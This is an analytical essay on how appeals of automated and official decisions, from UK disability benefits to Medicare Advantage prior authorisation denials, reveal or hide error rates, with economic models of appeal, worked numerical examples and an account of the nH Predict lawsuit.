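# Who Appeals Automated Decisions, and What Appeals Reveal About Errors

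## How does an appeal turn a wrong decision into a correction?

Governments and companies use software to decide or help decide who gets a disability benefit, a loan, a job interview or a visa, and which posts stay up on a platform. Some of those decisions are wrong. The standard remedy is an appeal, in which the person asks for the decision to change and somebody looks at it again. Many institutions also treat the results of appeals as a record of how often their systems make mistakes, although those results cover only the people who appealed.

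An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes by scoring, ranking or selecting cases. This definition is broad because software is used in different ways. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes some systems that decide alone and others whose output an official or manager consults, in fields including sentencing, hiring and lending. The law can be narrower. Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision is adverse if it refuses, removes or charges something, and favourable if it does the opposite.

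An appeal often starts with an internal review, in which the body that made the decision reconsiders it, and may then go to an independent body such as a tribunal or court. In the UK, most people who want to challenge a decision on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, before they can go to a tribunal. Officials make PIP decisions without automating them, but the government publishes counts for each stage, which few operators of automated systems do.

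Reviewers' powers also vary. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) write in *Designing for Contestation* that in Australia, a body that reviews the merits of a case can make a new decision, while a court on judicial review can only decide whether the process was lawful and, if it was not, order the original decision maker to decide again. They also ask whether an internal review by an algorithm would simply repeat the original decision.

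Here, a decision is wrong if the rules entitled the person to a different outcome, even if the decision maker read the file correctly. A parliamentary question on PIP, which Davies (2024) answered for the government in *Personal Independence Payment*, asked how many tribunal reversals came from a different conclusion on the same evidence, how many from what the claimant said at the hearing, and how many from new written evidence. The claimant was owed the money in all three cases, but the distinction matters a lot for repairing the system, because better judgement cannot make up for a medical letter missing from the file.

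### The steps between a mistake and its correction

Suppose a welfare agency's software matches a tenant to another person's wages, and her housing support stops. To get it back, she has to learn of the decision, see that it is wrong, blame someone who can fix it, file in time, supply evidence and persuade a reviewer. If she fails at any step, the mistake stands.

The best-known account of the early steps comes from the sociology of law. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, called them naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is telling oneself that an experience was harmful. Blaming turns the injury into a grievance, as the person holds somebody else at fault and believes something might be done about it. Claiming is telling the party at fault and asking for a remedy. In their example, shipyard workers with asbestosis took it for granted for years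 that a man who had installed insulation for a decade would have trouble breathing. Only when they came to see their condition as a problem (naming) could they hold the employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible (blaming) and ask for compensation (claiming).

The tenant can drop out in the same places. She may never get a letter. Lyons and colleagues, drawing on reports by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, list American states that used algorithmic systems and failed to tell people that a decision existed, explain it adequately or say how to appeal. If the letter does come, she may think the cut comes from a change in the rules, or that she filled in a form badly. Felstiner and colleagues point out that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or, if they do, to voice a grievance. She may also complain to her sister but not to the agency.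 Felstiner and colleagues held that most of the loss happens at these early stages, before any institution has a record of it. Their paper offers a research framework and no new data, so it doesn't estimate how large the losses are.

A companion survey, Miller and Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981), did measure the later ones. It used telephone interviews from January 1980, in which about 5,000 US households reported serious problems from the past three years, mostly with at least $1,000 at stake. These were disputes with people and organisations, long before automated decisions were common. Of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim, 449 to a dispute (the other side rejected or resisted the claim) and 50 to a court filing. The rates varied widely by type of grievance. Households with a grievance against government, which included trouble collecting benefits, made a claim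 85% of the time. Those who believed they had suffered discrimination, such as being refused a job or a home, made a claim 29% of the time, and only 8 in 1,000 of their grievances reached a court.

Those figures start with people who already felt wronged and blamed someone. The base of 1,000 leaves out anyone who was injured but never formed a grievance, so the survey understates how many people drop out between injury and claim, by an unknown amount. A "claim" was also broader than an appeal, because it included any request for redress, with no required form or deadline.

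Once the tenant has filed, she needs evidence, which Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes from an explanation. A loan applicant refused for "insufficient credit history" knows the reason but cannot check the data behind it or see how the system treated similar applicants. Teachers in Houston faced a similar problem when their school district used a statistical model to rate them and ended some of their contracts. The model's owner kept its code and method secret. According to Lyons and colleagues, twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they had no meaningful way to challenge the result.

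Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and compared those that had finished. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. This difference doesn't show that evidence caused the wins. Stewart thinks selection effects almost certainly account for it, because cases in which people obtain evidence differ in other ways from cases in which they don't. The group without evidence is also very small, and a single researcher did all the coding. All 168 cases had survived every earlier step, which very few adverse decisions do.

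### Four rates that are easy to confuse

The error rate is the share of all decisions of a given kind that are wrong, whether or not anyone appeals. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change in the appellant's favour, and the correction rate is the share of all adverse decisions that change through appeal. Institutions can calculate all of these from their own files except the error rate.

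Overturn rates get the most publicity, but they cover only contested decisions, so they don't show what share of all decisions are wrong. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that on EU platforms, where both software and people moderate content, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures over two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. For PIP, the tribunal's overturn rate is 67%, but tribunals overturned only 3% of the 3.3 million initial decisions made over five years, according to *Personal Independence Payment* (Timms, 2025), the minister's answer to another parliamentary question. The two figures differ because tribunals had heard only about 4% of the initial decisions, and 67% of 4% is a little under 3%.

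The 3% is no better as an error rate, because it leaves out the many cases that changed before a hearing. In DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026), 19% of the appeals that claimants lodged against initial decisions ended because the department conceded before the hearing. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right the first time* (2024) reports that, of 780,000 claims in 2019/20, 92,200 awards changed at mandatory reconsideration and another 59,400 on appeal, or about 20% altogether. The 3% and the 20% cover different years and count different units (claims in one, decisions in the other), so subtracting one from the other would be misleading, but much of the gap comes from which stages are counted. Both are also percentages of all initial decisions or claims, including awards that claimants were happy with. They would be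 higher as percentages of adverse decisions alone, which is how the correction rate is calculated.

In all of these figures, someone the department wrongly refused who never challenged the decision counts the same as someone it rightly refused.

### What the number of corrections depends on

Assume for the moment that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. Then every correction is a decision that was wrong, that somebody appealed and that a reviewer overturned, and the correction rate is a product of three terms (the upright bar means "given"):

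corrections per adverse decision = P(wrong) × P(appeal | wrong) × P(overturned | wrong and appealed)

Only the first term is the error rate. The second depends on whether people complete each step from learning of the decision to filing in time, and the third depends on the evidence and the reviewer. A change in the correction rate could come from any of the three.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Groups A and B each receive 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong in A and 200 are wrong in B. Wrongly denied people appeal 50% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, while rightly denied people appeal 10% of the time in A and 2% of the time in B. Reviewers overturn every wrong denial that reaches them and uphold every right one.

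| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals by wrongly denied people | 50 | 20 |
| Appeals by rightly denied people | 90 | 16 |
| All appeals | 140 | 36 |
| Corrections | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong denials left standing | 50 | 180 |
| Error rate among denials | 10% | 20% |
| Appeal rate | 14% | 3.6% |
| Overturn rate | 36% | 56% |
| Correction rate | 5% | 2% |

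Group B has twice as many errors as group A, but nine in ten of B's errors stay in place. Judged by corrections alone, A looks 2.5 times as error-prone as B. The appeal rate exaggerates A's errors relative to B's even more. The overturn rate ranks the groups correctly, but at 36% for A and 56% for B, it is far above their true error rates. The ranking is correct because, in these made-up numbers, a wrongly denied person in either group is five times as likely to appeal as a rightly denied one. Real groups may not share that ratio.

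Losses multiply over the four steps up to filing, which can produce a gap as wide as the one between 50% and 10%. If 84% of wrongly denied people get through each step, about half of them appeal, but if 56% do, only about a tenth appeal.

Felstiner and colleagues suspected that legal reforms such as small claims courts and waived court costs, which work late in the sequence, mostly help people who have already got past the early steps, and so may widen the inequality they are meant to reduce. The product shows how this could happen. If reviewers in the example used to catch only half of the wrong denials that came before them, and better training now lets them catch all, A gains 25 corrections and B gains 10, although B had twice as many errors to begin with.

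Real reviewers do sometimes overturn correct decisions. The count of overturned decisions then has a second part, which one has to add to the first:

P(right) × P(appeal | right) × P(overturned | right and appealed)

If reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong denials that people appeal and 10% of the right ones, they overturn 40 wrong denials and 9 right ones in A, 49 in all. In B, they overturn 16 wrong ones and, on average, 1.6 right ones, 17.6 in all. A now looks 2.8 times as error-prone as B, so the distortion grows a little in this case, though it could shrink with other numbers.

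If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, the number of corrections is the minimum number of errors. A then has at least 50 errors and B at least 20, regardless of how many errors went unappealed. If reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions, the number of corrections may exceed the number of errors. Even a system with no errors would have some decisions overturned if enough rightly denied people appealed.

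### A remedy and a source of information

Appeals give one person a remedy and give the institution information about its system. These two purposes have long been entangled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court gave welfare recipients a right to a hearing before their benefits stopped. According to *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the decision rested on the premise that court-like rights for individuals would make agencies' decisions more accurate. Agencies have still struggled to reach an adequate level of accuracy.

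Official guidance now explicitly includes the second purpose. In *Agency Appellate Systems* (2020), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists both error correction and "systemic awareness" as possible aims of an appeal system. In the playbook for its AI risk framework, NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to analyse the type, rate and results of users' appeals when evaluating an AI system. It also advises them to measure how many people give feedback and how many know they can, which is sensible because an appeal count means little without those figures.

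An appeal system can do well at the first purpose and badly at the second. In the example, everyone who was wrongly denied and appealed got a full remedy, but the totals still put the two groups in the wrong order. An agency that relied on those totals would send its trainers to the wrong office, the one that serves Group A. The main question from here on is how far real appeals can serve the second purpose. ACUS has had doubts about this for half a century. In *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), it observed that claimants often lack the resources or help to pursue an appeal, and told agencies to measure the accuracy of their decisions directly. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) gives the same advice more bluntly, saying that agencies should not rely solely on appeal decisions to judge quality because the cases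 that people appeal may not be representative.

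## When would appeals be a good guide to errors?

People often know things about their own case that an institution doesn't. For example, a tenant knows where she works, even if software has matched her to a stranger's wages. If people who know of such errors appeal and people without grounds don't, an agency can find its errors by reviewing only the cases that are appealed.

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, based an economic justification for appeals on this idea. He was writing about decisions made by judges, and asked why a society would pay for a second tribunal instead of spending the money on better trials. He argued that better trials cost more in every case, while an appeals tribunal hears only some cases, and disappointed litigants tend to bring it the ones with mistakes.

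### The separation condition

Suppose a benefit is worth $2,000, and reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong denials they see and 10% of the right ones. Suppose also that people know whether their own denial was wrong. An appeal is worth filing when the chance of winning times the gain exceeds the cost of appealing. The expected return is $1,600 for a wrongly denied person and $200 for a rightly denied one, so at any cost between those two figures only the wrongly denied appeal. If w is the chance that a wrongly denied person wins, r the chance that a rightly denied person wins, G the gain and c the cost, the condition is:

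w × G > c > r × G

If the cost of appealing falls outside this range, a fee or a subsidy can bring it back into range, as Shavell (1996) explains in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*. When appealing costs only $100, everyone appeals, but a $300 fee raises the cost to $400, and the rightly denied no longer appeal. When appealing costs $1,800, nobody appeals, but a $500 subsidy lowers the cost to $1,300, and only the wrongly denied appeal.

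When this condition is met, the appeal rate equals the error rate among adverse decisions. The number of appeals is then a better measure of error than the number of corrections, because the reviewers in this example miss a fifth of the errors. The range of workable costs is (w − r) × G wide, which is $1,400 here. It narrows as reviewers become less accurate, and if they overturned right and wrong denials equally often, no fee could separate wrong denials from right ones.

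Shavell (2010) reports in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that about three-quarters of appeals in American courts fail. Many of them probably come from people whose cases the trial court got right. If only wronged litigants appealed, appeals courts would have to be missing about three errors out of four, which is less likely.

Shavell's own explanation is that appealing costs the appellant too little. In his example, an appeal costs the appellant $40,000 and the other side and the court another $60,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The appellant gains by filing once the chance of success passes 16%, but the appeal covers its full cost only above 40%. He thought even crude estimates of these costs would justify fees well above the modest ones courts charge, though he accepted that large fees conflict with the view that fairness requires everyone to be able to appeal.

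### Changing one assumption at a time

The condition requires people to know whether the decision was wrong. Suppose instead that they have only a hunch, which is correct 80% of the time, and that 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong. Then 80 of the wrongly denied people would suspect an error, but so would 180 of the 900 rightly denied. Those 260 people would win about 32% of the time, which makes an appeal worth about $630 to each of them. The other 740 would win about 12% of the time, so an appeal would be worth about $240 to each. At a total cost of $400, only the people who suspect an error would appeal, and the agency would get 260 appeals that include 80 of the 100 errors. The range of workable costs also shrinks from $1,400 to about $390. With no information at all, everyone would expect the same 17% chance of winning, and either all of them would appeal or none would.

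In the next example, people again know whether their denials were wrong, but appealing costs one group more than the other. In group A, 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong and an appeal costs each person $100 in time and postage. In group B, 200 of 1,000 are wrong and an appeal costs each person $1,400, because people lose wages and pay for travel and translation. The agency charges both groups the same fee.

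| Fee | Total cost in A | Appeals in A (100 errors) | Total cost in B | Appeals in B (200 errors) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100 | 1,000 | $1,400 | 200 |
| $150 | $250 | 100 | $1,550 | 200 |
| $300 | $400 | 100 | $1,700 | 0 |

A $300 fee works perfectly in A but stops every appeal in B, which has twice as many errors and needed no fee. If the agency had tested the fee only in A, it would have had no warning that the fee would stop appeals in B.

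A fee of $150 works for both groups, but a single fee can work only if the groups' costs differ by less than the width of the workable range. If B's cost had been $1,500 or more, no single fee would have worked. If people had only the 80% hunches, a difference of about $390 would rule out a single fee. The agency could charge the groups different amounts, but then it would need to know what an appeal costs each person, including the unpaid time and the stress.

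In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber's model of US federal civil lawsuits centres on differences in how costly potential plaintiffs find litigation. They assumed that these differences are larger among individuals than among companies. In their model, this affects who sues, and therefore how often different kinds of plaintiff win.

When the amounts at stake vary, appeals leave out small errors and include many large claims that the agency was right to refuse. If appealing still costs $400 in total, a person wrongly denied a $400 benefit expects to get back $320 and doesn't appeal, while a person rightly denied a $10,000 benefit expects $1,000 and does. Setting the fee as a percentage of the disputed sum would help, but smaller claims don't take fewer hours to appeal.

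People also decide whether to appeal based on the chance of success they expect, which may be far from the real one. A claimant can be certain that the agency got her case wrong and still think she has only a 15% chance of persuading it. She then values the appeal at $300 and doesn't file because it would cost her $400, although its true expected value is $1,600. A person who was rightly denied but puts his chances at 30% does file. Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, modelled appeals in civil and criminal courts and found that if litigants are pessimistic enough, appeals courts correct few errors and do little to discipline trial judges.

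### Can a reviewer learn from the fact of an appeal?

If only wronged people appeal, then filing an appeal proves that there was an error. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that a rational judge would realise this and reverse every appealed decision. But then rightly denied people would win too. In the benefit example, their expected return would rise from $200 to $2,000, they would all file, and an appeal would no longer be evidence of an error. Judges would have to examine the merits again, which would deter weak appeals and make an appeal proof of error once more. Schwartz doubted that this game has any equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that nobody has a reason to change. He also thought it unlikely that weak appeals cost much more to bring than strong ones, so cost differences wouldn't deter them.

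Shavell anticipated this problem in his 1995 article, which proposed that procedural rules forbid judges to consider what an appeal implies about the case. Schwartz replied that a judge deciding the case would still have a reason to break the rule. In his 1996 response, Shavell said he had asked teachers of civil procedure, who agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason for a decision.

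That norm can stop a judge from writing the inference down, but the inference may still sway the judge. Even so, a reviewer who has to justify each reversal from the file can't rely on it much. Schwartz's objection is probably more serious for quick internal reviews in which the reviewer gives no reasons.

Schwartz's other criticism was that Shavell assumed people choose whether to appeal but treated the cases coming to the trial court as fixed. He thought this understated what better trials could achieve and so made appeals look more valuable than they are.

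### Better decisions without any appeals

The possibility of appeal can also improve decisions that nobody contests. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, modelled an adjudicator who wants something other than the correct outcome, such as a smaller award than the rules require. The adjudicator knows the correct award and what an appeal would cost the claimant. Because the claimant will appeal only if the shortfall is larger than that cost, the adjudicator keeps it just small enough to avoid an appeal. Awards are therefore closer to the correct amount than they would be if claimants couldn't appeal, even though no claimant does.

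This helps claimants, but it makes appeals a very poor guide to the number of errors. In the basic model, every decision is at least slightly wrong, yet no one appeals.

Shavell compared the threat of appeal with random monitoring, which is much like a random audit sample with penalties. Monitoring costs money even when nothing is wrong, while a threat of appeal costs nothing if nobody carries it out. But monitoring with a high enough expected penalty makes the adjudicator choose exactly the correct decision, so either method can be better. He compared how well each method controls adjudicators and what it costs. For measuring errors, an audit has the further advantage that it would find shortfalls too small to appeal.

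The threat of appeal protects people unequally if the adjudicator can tell who won't appeal. In one of Shavell's numerical examples, read in thousands of dollars, the correct award is $10,000 but the adjudicator would like to pay $2,000. An appeal costs $1,000 for 10% of claimants, $2,000 for 50% and $3,000 for 40%. If the adjudicator knows these shares but can't tell the claimants apart, it does best to award everyone $8,000. The 10% with the lowest costs then appeal and get the full $10,000, while the others accept $2,000 less.

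If the adjudicator could predict each claimant's costs, the awards would be $9,000, $8,000 and $7,000, and no one would appeal. The 40% who find it hardest to appeal would each lose another $1,000, because the adjudicator would no longer have to treat them like people who might appeal. Shavell doesn't discuss this kind of unequal treatment, but it follows from his assumptions. Software could make such predictions from records of past appeals, and an agency that used the predictions to keep its reversals down would produce the same pattern.

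In the basic model, a subsidy that covers the whole cost of appealing leads the adjudicator to make the correct decision every time. The subsidy then costs nothing because nobody needs to claim it. This wouldn't stop overpayments in benefit cases, where only the claimant can appeal. The threat of an appeal also can't influence software, which has no preferences, so the mechanism needs a person who adjusts the system to avoid appeals.

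### Why the cases that reach judgment are unusual

Even among people who do complain, the cases that end in a judgment are not typical. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) explains why this happens in civil lawsuits. A trial is expensive, so the two sides settle if they roughly agree on who would win. They go to trial when the plaintiff gives the claim a much higher chance of success than the defendant does, which happens mostly in close cases.

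*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) illustrates this with figures. Each side estimates, with some error, where the facts fall in relation to the legal standard. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the borderline and the defendant places it one standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of the errors) to the defendant's side, the plaintiff rates the plaintiff's chances at 50% and the defendant rates them at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both estimates move two standard deviations further towards the defendant, the chances become about 2% and 0.1%. If going to trial rather than settling would add combined costs equal to 20% of the sum at stake, the first dispute goes to trial and the second settles.

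The cases that go to trial therefore tend to be borderline, and about half fall on each side of the line between winning and losing. If this sorting is strong enough, plaintiffs win about 50% of trials whether 90% or 10% of the original claims were valid. Priest and Klein concluded that we can learn nothing from win rates about the quality of the underlying cases or how strict the law is.

Something similar may happen with PIP. If the DWP concedes the clearest mistakes before a hearing, the tribunal hears a harder set of cases than claimants lodged.

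Later research supports the claim that tried cases are unrepresentative. Klerman and Lee's best evidence comes from a study by Studdert and Mello, who had experts review the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims that didn't. The main exception is a study Klerman and Lee wrote with Helland on New York City cases with injury-type fee arrangements, in which lawyers take a share of the winnings. Settlements in those cases had almost the same average and spread as the expected value of trial awards, which suggests little or no selection of cases for trial.

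The 50% prediction has done worse. Nearly all studies of actual win rates find something other than 50%. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that the prediction holds as a limit. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the win rate approaches 50% as their predictions become perfectly accurate, but at that limit every case settles and there are no trials to observe. Priest and Klein believed that American courts were close to the limit, because only about 1% of cases went to trial and they assumed that the other 99% settled. But judges dispose of many cases on motions, and a better estimate of the settlement rate is about two-thirds.

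Klerman and Lee also argue that win rates reveal some information, because selection is only partial. They cite Siegelman and Donohue's study of US employment discrimination suits, which expected weaker cases in recessions, when people who lose a job have more trouble finding another and are more likely to sue. Plaintiffs did win less often in recessions, which shouldn't have happened if selection hid all differences in case quality.

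An overturn rate can therefore be useful for comparisons, as long as cases reach the reviewer in the same way. Different ways of selecting cases can produce very different rates. According to Shavell's 2010 article, US federal courts reverse about 20% of the decisions they must review, while the Supreme Court, which picks its own cases, reverses over 70%. If an agency's overturn rate doubles after it introduces a fee for appeals, its decisions may have become worse, or people with weak cases may have stopped appealing.

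## How many wrong decisions go unappealed?

Private health insurance for older Americans is one of the few fields with published counts of both denials and appeals. More than half of the people in Medicare, the US government's health programme for people aged 65 and over, belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed payment per member. The insurer usually requires prior authorisation for expensive care, meaning it must approve the treatment before the patient has it. Insurers use software, including AI, to review some requests for approval, but the published counts don't show which denials it influenced.

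According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy research organisation KFF, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Most were full denials, but the count includes partial ones, such as approving 10 therapy sessions when the doctor asked for 14. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials to the insurer. Insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part. The appeal rate ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

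Those totals cover services as different as wheelchairs and chemotherapy. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the federal health department's Office of Inspector General, covers only requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers in the study cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for post-acute and long-term care. In June 2024, they denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. NaviHealth, a contractor that UnitedHealth owns, handled half of all the requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials.

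### What 82 untested denials could hide

Take 100 of those nursing-facility denials. Patients appealed 18, and insurers overturned about 17 and upheld one. Nobody tested the other 82. Suppose that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. If none of the 82 was wrong, 17% of the denials were wrong. If all of them were, the figure is 99%. With a for the appeal rate and v for the overturn rate, the bounds are:

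a × v ≤ share of denials that are wrong ≤ a × v + (1 − a)

The distance between the bounds is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both bounds but doesn't bring them closer together.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives appeal and overturn rates for two costlier kinds of care, which the inspector general studied at the same 19 insurers. One is care at inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which treat people recovering from strokes, for example. The other is care at long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions.

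| Denials | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Nursing-facility denials could be wrong more than twice as often as the other two kinds of facility denial, as the overturn rates suggest, but the bounds are also consistent with their being wrong less often.

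We can narrow the range by assuming that unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones, which seems reasonable because people with good grounds have more reason to appeal. For nursing facilities, though, this only lowers the upper bound from 99% to 95%. The share of errors that went unappealed is just as uncertain. It could be zero, or 83% if all 82 untested denials were wrong along with the 17 that insurers overturned.

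### Was every overturned denial wrong?

The insurers dispute what the inspector general's figures mean. Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG’s MA post-acute findings* reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, attributed some denials to administrative causes, such as an out-of-network provider, a service the plan doesn't cover or a missing document. AHIP also said that insurers often overturn a denial because the doctor's office has since sent the missing information.

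The point about missing documents barely changes the lower bound because, as with PIP, a denial still counts as wrong if the patient met the rules but the paperwork was missing. AHIP's other examples matter more for the 82 untested denials. A patient whose chosen facility is outside the network may well know they have no grounds for appeal. If many of the 82 are like that, the true error rate is nearer the bottom of the range.

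Insurers may also overturn denials that were correct. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there would hurt the plan's star rating, the government's quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to grant them all. If one in five of the overturned nursing-facility denials had been correct, the lower bound would fall from 17% to about 14%.

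Appeals involving the other facilities can go to the same independent review, yet insurers overturned only 43% and 36% of them, so they don't concede everything. This is only a partial check on the idea, because those stays also cost more. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, pays an average of about $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital. Insurers therefore have more reason to defend denials of the more expensive stays. The pattern fits concessions on cheaper stays about as well as it fits careless first reviews of nursing-facility requests.

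UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing-facility appeals and overturned the denial in 99.7% of them, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. Decisions from a reviewer who reverses nearly every denial reveal very little about which denials were wrong. But UnitedHealth alone doesn't explain the overall rate of 95%, because the other insurers must also have overturned the denial in roughly nine in ten of their appeals.

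### Checking denials that nobody chose to appeal

A random audit sample avoids the bias that comes from studying only the decisions people appeal. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) randomly selected 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued between 1 and 7 June 2019, along with 250 refusals to pay for care already given. It excluded 70 of the 500 cases as ineligible, and experts in coverage rules reviewed the rest. If a case depended on medical need, a physician read the records, and a panel of three had to agree before the service was counted as necessary.

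The office estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved the care. That comes to 1,631 denials in one week at these insurers. A simple random sample of about 200 cases would leave a margin of four or five percentage points either way, so the estimate is rough, but it is far below 80%.

In one of the wrong denials, an insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it had supplied a cane within the past five years and its own criteria allowed only one such device in that time. Medicare had no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with a cane. Another insurer refused a bladder treatment because it said records were missing, though they were already in the file. It reversed that denial after the inspector general asked for the case.

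Insurers could overturn most appealed denials even if only 13% of all denials were wrong, because wrong denials may be more likely to be appealed. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 75 appeals and a little over 60 reversals. If the audit's 13% held all year and at every insurer, 130 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. Assuming that the reversed denials were all wrong and the upheld ones were all right, about 70 of the 925 unappealed denials were wrong, or about 8%, compared with about 80% of the appealed ones.

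On these assumptions, wrongly denied patients appealed 46% of the time and rightly denied patients less than 2% of the time, so more than half of the wrong denials went unappealed. The gap between the two rates is still much larger than most critics of appeals would expect, and close to what Shavell's argument requires.

The calculation depends heavily on the reversals being real errors by the audit's standard. Some denials may instead have been reversed because new documents arrived or the insurer conceded. If only half of the reversals were real errors, 100 unappealed denials would have been wrong, and wrongly denied patients would have appealed 23% of the time.

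The audit could also have undercounted or overcounted wrong denials. Its reviewers saw only the records that insurers supplied, so they could have missed patients whose entitlement rested on a letter that never reached the file. The audit could also have counted some permissible denials as wrong, because the inspector general could not tell whether regulators would have allowed some of those based on insurers' own criteria. A federal rule has since made clear that, from 2024, prior authorisation cannot make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's.

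The 13% figure also doesn't apply to nursing facilities in 2024, where reversals alone came to 17% of denials, because it is an average across many services from five years earlier. An audit of the nursing-facility denials would settle much of the dispute with the insurers, particularly if the auditors recorded whether each document was in the file at the time of the denial.

### The software behind the denials

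The best-known software in this field is naviHealth's nH Predict. It compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long they will stay in a nursing facility and where they will go afterwards. That description is largely undisputed, but the parties to a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in 2023 disagree about whether the software has determined anyone's coverage.

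In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care, disciplined employees who departed from its predictions, and knew the tool had a 90% error rate. They also allege that the company relied on few patients appealing, only about 0.2%.

The 90% is an overturn rate, which the plaintiffs infer from their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or before administrative law judges. They offer it as proof that the software is inaccurate. Their 0.2% appeal rate comes from KFF data on a different market, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act exchanges, mostly to people under 65. Even if both figures were right for nH Predict, they would be compatible with any error rate from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

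UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps staff arrange a patient's discharge and choose dates for reviewing whether the stay should continue. The company says that only physicians can deny coverage and that they do so without relying on the tool. It adds that the staff who handle prior authorisation have not used nH Predict for any part of that work since May 2023.

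If staff stopped using nH Predict for admission requests more than a year before June 2024, the 97% overturn rate for naviHealth's denials that month is no evidence about the tool, because those denials were refusals of admission. The lawsuit is mostly about decisions to end stays that had already begun, which the inspector general's figures don't cover.

No court has ruled on which account is correct. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that remain rest on the insurance contract and concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents, granting at least part of what the plaintiffs wanted in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth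 to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. That September, in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company again denied the main allegations and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. Under Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Even a win for the plaintiffs might not produce an error rate, because the judge dismissed the claims that would have required the court to decide whether patients were entitled to more care.

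*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) lists lawsuits making similar allegations against Humana, which also used naviHealth, and against Cigna, over a different system.

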